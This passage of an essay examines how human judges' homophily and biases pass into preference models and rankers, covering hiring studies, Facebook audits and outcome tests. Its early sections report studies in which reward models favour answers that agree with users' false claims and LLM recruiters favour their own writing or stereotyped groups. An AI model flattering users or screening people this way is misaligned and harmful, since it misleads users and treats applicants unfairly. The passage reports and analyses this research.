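Annotators favoured agreement only modestly, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the popular view that people simply reward flattery. But the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, shows that some groups of judges do reward agreement with bad moral claims. A preference model could also learn from valid claims to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims.

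Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

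It isn't clear how much of this is homophily. An annotator may prefer the agreeable answer because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistaken belief, and only the second motive involves similarity to the judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second motive is important, the bias should be strongest where annotators judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Annotators did this for both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. Yet the overall gaps given above are 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, so writing the prompt can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is loose, though, because in 70% of the Community Alignment pairs the two answers were equally agreeable.

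Information about the user can have the same effect as the judge's type did in the hiring model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 language models. Some of that increase probably doesn't come from matching the user, since a conversation with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement.

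*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) distinguishes a fixed preference for a group from a preference for answers that fit the group. In its experiment, a reward model scored identical answers to prompts that differed only in the race or sex they mentioned. Scores were higher by a constant of about 0.24 when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. That constant has no effect under a common training method that compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher when they were tailored to the group in the prompt, and training would reinforce that. In the hiring records, by contrast, pooling removed the relation to the judge and left a fixed bonus for one type.

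### Who the annotators are

Who is on a panel matters only if different kinds of judges choose differently, and several studies suggest they do. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on the ratings of different groups differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness.

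Members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel balanced by sex and race could therefore still be unbalanced in unrecorded ways. The study also did not measure whether an answer resembled the person rating it, so it shows that background matters but does not show homophily.

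Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, come closer to the case of a panel with only one type of judge. They turned answers from US opinion surveys into preference data for 13 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people on low incomes, and trained four language models separately on each group's data. They then tested the models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Before training, the models chose a given group's answer 29% of the time. Afterwards, they chose their own group's answer 41% of the time and another group's 28%. Some developers train models this way deliberately to represent a group, but developers who accidentally recruit annotators from one group could get a similar model without knowing it. Prompting may not fix this kind of mismatch. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched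 the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and that instructions to adopt a group's perspective were not enough to correct this.

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of people. Movva and colleagues searched seven datasets for the features that best predicted annotators' choices. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informality, which annotators in two other datasets marked down. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while annotators for HH-RLHF preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so the source of each comparison becomes another piece of hidden context.

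Comparisons also can't reveal a preference if the options never differ in the relevant way. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values. The 21 language models they tested almost always gave secular answers in English. Sets of four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional one only about 15% of the time, so annotators who wanted one could rarely choose it. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised that figure to 60%. Similarly, if a firm interviews only A-types, its records will show no preference for A-types, even if its interviewers strongly favour them.

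### When the judge is a language model

Employers increasingly use language models to screen résumés, and applicants use them to write résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether the screening model favours its own writing. They removed the opening summary from 2,245 real résumés written before chatbots were common. Nine language models then wrote new summaries from the facts in the rest of each résumé. Acting as a recruiter, each model compared two summaries of the same person, one its own and one by the applicant or another model, and chose the stronger. The researchers kept the models' summaries to typical human lengths and randomised the order, because models can favour longer texts or whichever comes first.

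Self-preference was measured as the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the other. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. The judge in the running example, who picks the similar candidate 69% of the time, has a gap of 38 points.

Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones, by 26 to 98 points. The models may just write better, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as vocabulary, tone and closeness to the rest of the résumé. Five of the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still had gaps of 67 to 82 points, while two smaller ones had gaps of 28 and 12. Because no list of text features captures everything that makes a summary good, the researchers also asked people to compare some of the pairs without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B tended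 to choose their own summaries even when these people thought the applicant's was better. This check used only three people and 30 pairs for each matchup.

The results were much more mixed when the rival summary came from another model. After the same adjustments for text features, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over LLaMA's by about 16, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. With human judgments as the measure of quality, none of the three models favoured itself over the others by a statistically significant margin. The models may favour a polished style that many of them share more than they favour their own work in particular.

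To see how this could affect applicants, the researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés. These came from five people, each with one version containing a human-written summary and another containing the model's own. Depending on the occupation, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicant pools don't contain two versions of every résumé, and the models in the study are now old, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size today.

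Two simple remedies reduced the gap:

| Judge | No remedy | Told to ignore who wrote the résumé | Majority vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Much of the vote's effect may come from adding noise, even though it looks like the better remedy. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, the large model would decide the outcome only when the coins disagreed, which is half the time, so its self-preference gap would halve. Xu and colleagues report how far self-preference fell but not whether the panel chose better summaries.

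A model that rewards its own style of writing resembles the interviewers in Rivera's study who treated their own way of working as the standard. In both cases, the judgement depends on how similar the candidate is to the judge, so the same candidate can do well with one judge and badly with another.

The usual defences of human homophily don't apply to a language model, however. It won't share an office with the new hire, so it doesn't benefit from pleasant company. It also has no inside knowledge like the Yale banker's, because both summaries describe the same person. Learning to row takes years, but an applicant who guesses which model the employer uses can match its style in a minute. Once most applicants match it, the style will no longer distinguish them, and the penalty will fall on those who still write their own summaries.

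A panel of interviewers may include B-types who offset the A-types, as in the pooled example, but an employer that screens everyone with one model has only one type of judge. If developers then train a preference model on that judge's verdicts, the new model can learn the judge's full bias as a fixed bonus for one style of writing.

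## How trained rankers enlarge a bias and rebuild deleted features

A ranker scores a set of options and sorts them by score. If a firm trains one on an interviewer's decisions, the ranker can favour people like the interviewer more consistently than the interviewer did, even when it learns exactly how much weight the interviewer gave to similarity. This is because the ranker leaves out the interviewer's inconsistency, and leaving it out is also a large part of why such systems work well.

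### Models that beat the judges they copy

The classic demonstration is Goldberg (1970), *Man Versus Model of Man*, which used 29 psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores, then compared both the ratings and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses.

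The regressions used no information about the diagnoses, yet they usually predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31.

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". People who are bored, tired or distracted may rate the same patient differently on different occasions, and these random differences can only make the ratings less accurate. A regression applies the same weights every time, but it misses telling combinations of scores that a clinician may notice and a linear formula cannot express. On Goldberg's average figures, removing the inconsistency raised the correlation by about 0.07, and missing the combinations lowered it by about 0.05.

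*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that models of psychologists outperformed the psychologists themselves in 26 of 29 cases. Dawes had found the same in 1971 for evaluations of applicants to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon. The one published exception Dawes knew of concerned bank loan officers, who correctly predicted whether a firm would go bankrupt 74% of the time, against 72% for models of them. That exception was doubtful, because when Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models outperformed their loan officers.

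Averaging several judges also removes noise. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model. A regression fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. It had little noise left to remove because averaging had already cancelled most of the random errors.

Neither method removes an error that a judge makes every time. If all 29 psychologists had given one scale too much weight, their average and every regression would have done so too. The weight a judge gives to similarity, if it is an error, is an error of this kind.

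### From a tendency to a certainty

In the running example, the function σ represents the judge's inconsistency, which is equivalent to adding random noise with a variance of about 3.3 to the difference between two candidates' scores. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates and half of them resemble the judge. Across random pairs, differences in skill then have a variance of 2, and differences in similarity, multiplied by 0.8, have a variance of 0.32. The total variance, including the noise, is about 5.6, so similarity accounts for about 6% of the variation behind the judge's choices.

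A ranker that learns the score q + 0.8s leaves out the noise, so similarity accounts for 0.32/2.32, or about 14%, of the variation in its scores. Removing the noise increases similarity's share of the variation even though its weight is still 0.8.

Sorting by score enlarges the bias further. When two candidates are equally skilled, the judge picks the similar one 69% of the time. The ranker puts the similar one first every time, because its score is 0.8 higher and sorting depends only on which score is higher. The table compares the judge and the ranker on pairs in which only one candidate resembles the judge.

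| What happens | Judge | Ranker |
|---|---|---|
| The similar candidate wins, when skill is equal | 69% | 100% |
| The similar candidate wins, when skill varies | 64% | 71% |
| The more skilled candidate wins, when skill varies | 71% | 79% |

The ranker is better than the judge at finding skill, but it is also more partial. A dissimilar candidate who leads in skill by more than 0.8 units benefits, because the ranker always chooses them and the judge sometimes wouldn't. With a smaller lead, the candidate would have had a 31% to 50% chance of being chosen by the judge, but has no chance with the ranker. A firm that checked only the skill of its new hires would see a real improvement.

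The ranker enlarges the bias most when the candidates are closely matched. If earlier screening has cut the standard deviation of skill to 0.25, the judge picks the similar candidate 68% of the time and the ranker does so 99% of the time. A ranker would therefore change the outcome most at firms that screen as hard as those Rivera studied.

A firm could avoid the jump from 69% to 100% by having the system choose at random, with the same odds as the judge. That would bring back the judge's inconsistency and the second chances that came with it. But few firms would pay for a system that sometimes picks the candidate it scores lower.

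### Films, strangers and a countdown clock

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether rankers learn more favouritism from hurried choices than from careful ones. They start from a model of how someone decides whether to engage with an item, such as a friend's post:

P(engage) = σ(u(1 − b·g)).

Here u is how much the person values the item, g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the person's own group and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bias. Agan and colleagues assume that b is larger when people choose quickly. If u is 2 and b is 0.3, the person engages with an own-group item 88% of the time and an equally valued out-group item 80% of the time.

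The term b·g plays the same role as the similarity weight, but it multiplies the item's value instead of adding to it. As a result, the formula favours the out-group when u is negative, because shrinking u towards zero makes engagement more likely. Any item that people choose less than half the time has a negative u, and participants in the experiments chose fewer than one in five of the films on offer. The equation is best read as a sketch of the idea, which a bonus added to the item's value, as in the running example, would have expressed better.

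The model also gives a reason why a ranker might be more biased than the people it learns from. A ranker has only a new post's recorded features, so it predicts how much someone will like the post from the average response to earlier posts with the same features. If users slight some posts by out-group friends, the ranker can give lower scores to all similar posts by out-group friends. If it pools data from many users, it can also apply some users' bias to others who never had it.

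In the first experiment, 981 people in the United States looked through 42 films, three at a time, and picked four that they might want to watch. Each film came with a real review and a recommender's name, which the researchers had assigned at random to suggest a particular race and gender. The names therefore carried no information about the films. The researchers gave half of the participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. They gave the other half five minutes, told them it was not much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds, which one participant called "kind of scary".

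The researchers then trained one ranker on the unhurried choices and another on the hurried ones. Each was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and used ten features such as the film's rating, the participant's favourite genre and the race and gender of both people. They tested both rankers on the same set of participants, whose choices they had not used in training. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men, which made the own group simpler to define.

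| Experiment | Favouritism in unhurried choices | In hurried choices | In the ranker trained on unhurried choices | In the ranker trained on hurried choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The points show how many percentage points more likely people were to choose a film recommended by a member of their own group, and the places show how much higher the ranker put such films in the list. In the first experiment, people chose a film recommended by an out-group member 17.8% of the time, so 3.1 points is a noticeable advantage. The unhurried figure is uncertain because Agan and colleagues give 1.4 points in their text, but their regression table has 0.9, which is not statistically significant. The difference between hurried and unhurried favouritism is statistically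 significant.

In the second experiment, neither figure for the choices is statistically significant, but both rankers clearly favoured own-group members. Agan and colleagues see this as a strength of studying algorithms. A ranker averages over factors missing from its data, which makes a difference between groups easier to detect. In their simulation with 50 clicks, the average p-value for a small true difference is 0.42 in the raw clicks and 0.09 in a regression's predictions of them.

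Chance may also explain some of these numbers, because a regression that includes group membership gives every own-group item the same estimated bonus, including any random error in it. Testing the predictions then shows that the ranker treats the groups differently, but not that the judges did. The second experiment gives some reason to suspect chance, because the hurried choices showed slightly less favouritism than the unhurried ones but produced the more partial ranker. Whether prejudice or chance caused the ranker's bias hardly matters to someone whose recommendation ends up three places lower, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer what the judges were like from what the ranker does.

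Group membership may also have stood out because the rankers had little other predictive information. Agan and colleagues point out that when the recorded features explain only a small part of people's choices, even a modest group effect can be a large part of what a ranker can predict. The earlier calculation with 6% and 14% applies here too, in data where most of the variation is noise.

A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased list. Another 757 white men, all hurried, saw the films either in random order or in an order set by a ranker trained on the second experiment's hurried choices. The ranker placed films recommended by white men or others in the participants' own group about eight places higher than the rest. Participants favoured their own group by 0.8 points with the random order, which could be chance, and by 4.3 points with the ranked order, mainly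 because people start at the top of a list and stop when they have enough. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty. If a firm trained its next ranker on choices like these, the new training data would contain more favouritism than the old data, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

The most important claim, that haste makes the favouritism worse, rests on the first experiment, because the second did not reproduce the effect in participants' choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) registers a larger repeat, with a planned sample of 3,200 white men. Some of the hurried participants would get only one minute, because the researchers did not know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The study could detect a difference of 2.1 points between hurried and unhurried favouritism, the same size as in the first experiment. The registry entry, last updated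 in July 2025, lists no results.

### The Facebook audits

Laboratory choices about films have low stakes, and the researchers built the rankers themselves. To test whether a commercial system shows the same pattern, Agan and colleagues ran the Facebook audits that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. News Feed, which orders posts, learns from scrolling and clicking, while People You May Know, which suggests friends, learns from users' decisions about whom to befriend. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts, by about 0.2 standard deviations on a combined measure.

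In the United States, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with an interviewer over video. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post by a person among the first 60 items in their feed, and the interviewer noted each poster's apparent race. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by friends of other races that the user wanted to see just as much. Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of a user's ratings appeared about as high as other-race posts in the second-lowest quarter.

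For friend suggestions, 436 of these users went through the first 60 names. The own-group advantage was −0.24 places, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

The researchers repeated both audits with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed put posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The difference for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but with so few users the true figure could be as high as 0.84. The Indian data are therefore weaker evidence that the two systems differ.

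A place or so in a list of 60 is a small effect, though Facebook applies it to billions of people every day. Its cause is less clear. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see how either system works and that the two differ in more ways than the speed of users' decisions. They also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. Users may have hidden a preference for their own group, but none of the 50 asked guessed that the study was about race, and it isn't obvious why they would hide the preference for posts and not for friends. Excluding posts by relatives made little difference. Other kinds of closeness could still matter, since people may spend more time with friends of their own race and Facebook's systems may have detected this. The sample was also young, with an average age of 27, and had larger shares of women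 and Asian users than the country as a whole.

Together, the film experiments and the audits make it likely that rankers can show more favouritism than the people they learn from would endorse. Some evidence suggests that haste is the cause. If it is, slower decisions would make better training data, at least for judges who favour similar people mainly when hurried.

### What deleting a feature does

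A firm that found a similarity weight in its ranker might delete s from the records and train again. Suppose the résumés still show who plays squash, and 70% of squash players resemble the judge, compared with 20% of other candidates. Playing squash is unrelated to skill, and the judge cares about it only to the extent that squash players tend to resemble the judge.

While s is in the data, squash gets a weight of zero, because it adds nothing to what s already says. Once s is gone, a linear score has to estimate it. The average similarity is 0.7 among squash players and 0.2 among everyone else, and each unit of similarity is worth 0.8, so squash gets a weight of

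0.8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.40.

Deleting the feature created a bonus for squash that the judge never gave. Training with s and then removing its weight would have left the weight on squash at zero. Three in ten squash players get the 0.40 bonus even though they don't resemble the judge, while candidates who resemble the judge but don't play squash get nothing.

Deleting the similarity feature does reduce the bias in this case. If a fifth of the candidates play squash, the average advantage of similar candidates over dissimilar ones falls from 0.8 to 0.15. In general, the surviving advantage is 0.8 × R², where R² is the share of the variation in similarity that the remaining features can explain. Squash alone explains 19% of it, but résumés also list universities, home towns, previous employers and languages. If all these together explained 90%, the surviving advantage would be 0.72. Deletion would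 then barely reduce the bias and would make it harder to find, because the list of weights would no longer include one labelled "similarity".

### Anonymised résumés in Singapore

Researchers can measure how much a résumé reveals after the obvious details are removed. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) did so for Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They took 100 real job advertisements and had a language model write a suitable résumé for each, without a name. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Malay candidate might have volunteered at a mosque, and a male candidate might build his own computers. With the 100 originals, this made 4,100 résumés. Qualifications and experience were identical across all versions for a given job.

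Language models could tell who the candidates were meant to be. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores were between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. To find out which details gave the candidates away, Tan and colleagues took them out one kind at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash on what remained:

| What the résumé still listed | Score for ethnicity | Score for gender |
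|---|---|---|
| None of the added details | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A line saying that a candidate speaks Tamil was enough to reveal ethnicity. No single line revealed gender, but several weak clues together did, as they would reveal similarity in the running example. Languages were always removed last, so the test does not show how well the model could have guessed ethnicity from hobbies or volunteering alone. Thirty-two human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well as the models.

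Tan and colleagues then had 18 models act as recruiters. In one task, a model compared each version with the original résumé, which lacked the extra section. If the added details did not matter, every group would win half the time. In the other task, a model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. Averaged over the models, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 6.5 percentage points in the first task and 6.3 in the second. Résumés that suggested Chinese men did best overall. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring.

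Relevance to the job doesn't seem to fully explain these preferences. A recruiter filling an engineering post could reasonably prefer someone from a robotics club to someone who bakes, but the groups came in a similar order in occupations dominated by men, in those dominated by women and in the rest. When Tan and colleagues changed only the language, for jobs that did not ask for one, the Chinese-associated version won most often with all four models they tried. The researchers deliberately chose strong stereotypes, so the gaps in real hiring could be smaller.

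Asking the models to explain themselves did not reduce the average gap between groups. When they had to write two or three sentences before deciding, the gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the pattern across models was not statistically significant, so these results don't show that explanations make the bias worse.

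The study tested general language models that had not been trained on one firm's decisions. It therefore shows that a model can infer a candidate's group from hobbies and languages, but it doesn't show where a preference for that group comes from or measure how similar candidates are to a judge. A ranker trained on a firm's own verdicts would have the same clues and would use them to favour whatever its interviewers had favoured.

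### Two institutions that copied their own selections

The program at St George's Hospital Medical School did copy one institution's decisions, and it shows the whole sequence. It reconstructed race from surname and place of birth, just as the ranker above reconstructs similarity from squash. A staff member had tuned the program by hand, so the effect does not depend on modern machine learning and needs only a biased target and a feature that lets the program reproduce the bias.

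The program also removed the panel's inconsistency. Once it did all the initial selection, an applicant with a penalised surname who scored just below the cutoff had no chance of being assessed by a more generous reader.

Enlarging a bias can make it easier to detect. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool exposed a gender bias that people had missed in the company's own decisions. A judge's inconsistent verdicts hide a pattern because any single rejection could have had some other cause, but anyone with access to a ranker can give it two résumés that differ in one respect and compare the scores. In the running example, an investigator who tested the judge with one pair of equally skilled candidates would have a 31% chance of seeing the dissimilar one win, and might then think nothing was wrong. The same test would reveal the ranker's bias, because the ranker would score the similar candidate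 higher.

Like the St George's case, Amazon's is not evidence of homophily.

### When employers share a model

Inconsistency also protects candidates because most people apply to more than one firm. Suppose a candidate who does not resemble the judges in the running example competes at each of ten firms against an equally skilled rival who does. If each firm has its own judge with a similarity weight of 0.8, and the judges' moods are independent, the candidate loses all ten times with a probability of 0.69 to the power of ten, or about 2.4%. If all ten firms use a single ranker with the same bias, the candidate is certain to lose all ten times.

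Different models could have a milder version of the same effect if their developers train them in similar ways. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models from ten developers, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version trained further to follow instructions and give good answers. In each test, a model read a job vacancy and two candidates' profiles and chose which candidate to call back. The researchers built the profiles from US labour market data for 76 occupations, and varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age.

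A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model's result had been an independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have met this definition. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

Most of that increase came from agreement about qualifications, not from prejudice. Measures of how well a candidate matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' decisions and 16.5% in the post-trained models', while race, gender and age explained about 1.5% in both. Post-training had made the models less noisy and better at the task, much like Goldberg's regressions, so they rejected the same people. It is fairer for nine models to reject a candidate for lacking the right skills than for being 50, but in either case the candidate is rejected by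 all nine.

Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age, mostly because of age. The rate averaged 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training had lowered older candidates' chances of a callback by 3.6 percentage points, with a drop in eight of the ten models. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates slightly, but post-training did not consistently change this.

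All ten were fairly small models with downloadable weights, and they read lists of traits instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not carry over to the systems employers use. The contrast with human employers still deserves attention. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which US employers called back Black applicants less often than white ones, but the gap varied greatly between companies. An applicant who met prejudice at one company could therefore hope for better treatment at the next. An employer whose model marks down older applicants cannot tell from its own records whether they are getting interviews elsewhere, and Bone and colleagues argue that a regulator would have to compare audits from many firms to find out.

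## Testing which criteria a judge would stand by

A firm that finds a similarity weight of 0.8 in its ranker has to decide whether to keep it. The judge may want similar colleagues, expect them to stay longer or work better in a team, overrate their skill, or give in to an impulse that soon passes. The judge's past choices fit all four explanations equally well. The firm can run experiments to distinguish them, because they predict different choices when the firm changes what the judge knows or how the judge decides.

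### Changing the conditions of the choice

The firm could have the judge compare many pairs of candidates as usual and many more under one changed condition, then estimate the similarity weight for each set. If a single explanation accounts for the whole 0.8, the new weights should look like this:

| Why the judge favours similar candidates | Judge also sees forecasts of retention and teamwork | Judge also sees scored work samples | Judge has more time |
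|---|---|---|---|
| Wants similar colleagues | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expects them to stay longer or work better in a team | About 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overrates their skill | 0.8 | About 0 | 0.8 |
| Acts on impulse | 0.8 | 0.8 | Below 0.8 |

Real judges probably have mixed motives. With the earlier split of 0.3 for company, 0.2 for retention and 0.3 for overrated skill, the forecasts would lower the weight to 0.6, the work samples to 0.5, and both together to 0.3.

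Small changes like these are hard to detect. When two candidates are equally skilled and the weight on similarity falls from 0.8 to zero, the similar candidate's wins drop from 69% to 50%, and the firm would have a good chance of detecting this with about 100 pairs under each condition. If the weight falls only to 0.6, the wins drop to 65%, and the firm would need almost 1,800 pairs under each condition. No interviewer will judge that many, so the firm would have to pool results from several interviewers, who may favour similar candidates for different reasons.

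Each result also has more than one possible cause. If the weight falls once the judge sees retention forecasts, the judge may have been using similarity to predict retention. But adding any figure draws attention away from the hobbies and gives the judge a clue about what the firm wants considered. A comparison group should therefore see an equally prominent figure that predicts nothing. If the weight stays at 0.8, the judge may want similar colleagues, distrust the forecasts, or care about something the forecasts leave out, such as who will be easy to manage.

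Someone who doesn't know the candidates should score the work samples, because a judge who overrates similar people could overrate their samples too. Even if the judge then gives similarity less weight, that would not prove that the judge had overrated anyone. The employer in Cornell and Welch's model, who knows less about dissimilar applicants, would also favour similar ones less after seeing good evidence of everyone's skill. Changes in the ratings could show which explanation is right. In an unscreened pool, the average rating of similar candidates should fall after the judge sees the work samples if the judge had overrated them. If the judge only lacked information about dissimilar candidates, each group's average should barely change, but the ratings of strong dissimilar candidates should rise and those of weak ones should fall.

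Better information doesn't always remove the preference. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2023) cites an experiment by Hedegaard and Tyran in which Danish students preferred co-workers of their own ethnicity even after learning how productive the candidates were.

If favouritism is an impulse, more time should weaken it. Agan and colleagues compared hurried and unhurried people in two film experiments, but only one found more favouritism in the hurried choices. Haste also makes choices more random, which moves the similar candidate's win rate towards 50% even if the judge's motives stay the same. This randomness weakens the effects of similarity and skill equally, so the firm should measure the effect of similarity relative to the effect of skill under the same time limit. A judge can also use extra time to build a better case for the candidate they already like.

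Hiding the hobbies section lowers the weight given to shared hobbies whatever the explanation, because judges can't favour a resemblance they can't see. The firm learns more if it asks for a provisional choice, then reveals the hobbies and lets the judge revise. A judge who wants similar colleagues, or who uses similarity to predict who will stay, has a reason to switch to the similar candidate. A judge who favours similarity only on impulse should usually keep the first choice, but people also keep a choice simply because they have made it.

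A firm could easily conclude by mistake that a judge wants similar colleagues, because that is the explanation left when nothing else lowers the weight the judge gives to resemblance. The firm can test this explanation more directly by changing who will work with the new hire. If Vivian, the law partner who pictured sharing a table with an associate at 2 a.m., wants similar colleagues, she should care less about resemblance when she picks someone for an office in another city. Her forecast of how well they would work together would also matter less there, so the firm needs the teamwork forecasts as well to tell the two explanations apart.

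### Comparing how hires perform

Many firms already record how well their hires do, and an outcome test uses those records to look for favouritism. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1957. If interviewers set a lower bar for people like themselves, then among marginal hires (those who only just got in), the candidates similar to the interviewer should perform worse than the dissimilar ones.

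Comparing the average performance of each group can give the wrong answer. In the earlier calculation, the employer's estimates of quality have a standard deviation of 0.89 for similar applicants and 0.71 for everyone else. If the employer sets the same bar for both groups and hires every applicant with an estimate above 1, the similar hires have an average quality of 1.45 and the dissimilar hires 1.32, because more of the similar hires are far above the bar. Someone who looked only at averages would conclude that the employer demands more of similar people. If the employer lowered the bar for similar applicants to 0.85, the averages would be 1.33 and 1.32, and the same person would conclude that the employer treats both groups equally.

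Marginal hires are hard to identify because interviewers often don't record their doubts about a candidate. The firm also has no performance data for the people it turned down, but if it assigns applicants to interviewers at random, it can estimate a range for how many of them would have done well. Suppose a lenient interviewer hires 60% of applicants, and 70% of those hires do well. Then 42% of all applicants would do well, 18% would not, and the other 40% are unknown, so the true share who would do well is between 42% and 82%. A strict interviewer who sees the same kind of applicants hires 40%, of whom 75% do well. Those successful hires are 30% of all applicants, so between 20% and 87% of the people the strict interviewer rejected would have done well. Without the lenient interviewer's results, the range would be 0% to 100%.

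Later performance also depends on how managers treat people after hiring them. Benson and colleagues describe research in a French grocery chain, where minority cashiers were on average as productive as others, but less productive under managers who showed more bias on a psychological test. These managers seem to have neglected them rather than treated them badly. On a fruit farm, managers on a fixed wage helped the workers they were socially connected to at the expense of others, but stopped when their pay depended on performance. A firm could therefore find that similar hires do better and wrongly conclude that its interviewers had chosen well.

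Outcome tests can detect discrimination based on preferences or false stereotypes, but not discrimination that uses a person's group as an accurate predictor (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020). An interviewer would pass the test if they favoured candidates like themselves exactly as much as those candidates' better retention justified.

### Same-race hiring at a large retailer

Benson and colleagues didn't need to identify the marginal hires because they looked at how much performance varied as well as its average. They studied 48,755 white, Black and Hispanic salespeople hired by 7,892 managers at 997 stores of a US retailer between 2009 and 2015. Productivity was easy to measure because the company compared each person's sales per hour with a target set by headquarters.

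Managers hired more people of their own race. After adjusting for store, department and month, 20.2% of Hispanic managers' hires were Hispanic, compared with 16.1% of white managers' hires. Averaged across the three races, the gap was 3.6 percentage points. Benson and colleagues considered three possible causes, which predict different patterns of sales:

| Possible cause | Average sales of same-race hires | Variation in their sales |
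|---|---|---|
| Managers set a lower bar for their own race | Lower | Higher |
| Managers judge applicants of their own race more accurately | Higher | Lower |
| People work better under a manager of their own race | Higher | Higher |

A lower bar lets in more weak performers, which reduces average performance and increases its variation. More accurate judgment keeps weak performers out. If people work better under a manager of their own race, more of them end up far above the bar.

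The researchers compared the gap between Hispanic workers under Hispanic and white managers with the same gap for white workers, because the first gap alone could arise if one group of managers simply ran better departments. They did the same for the other pairs of races.

| Pair of races | Average productivity, same-race minus cross-race | Same-race variance as a share of cross-race variance |
|---|---|---|
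| Black and Hispanic | +2.1 points | 82% |
| White and Hispanic | +1.4 points | 96% |
| White and Black | +0.7 points | 98% |

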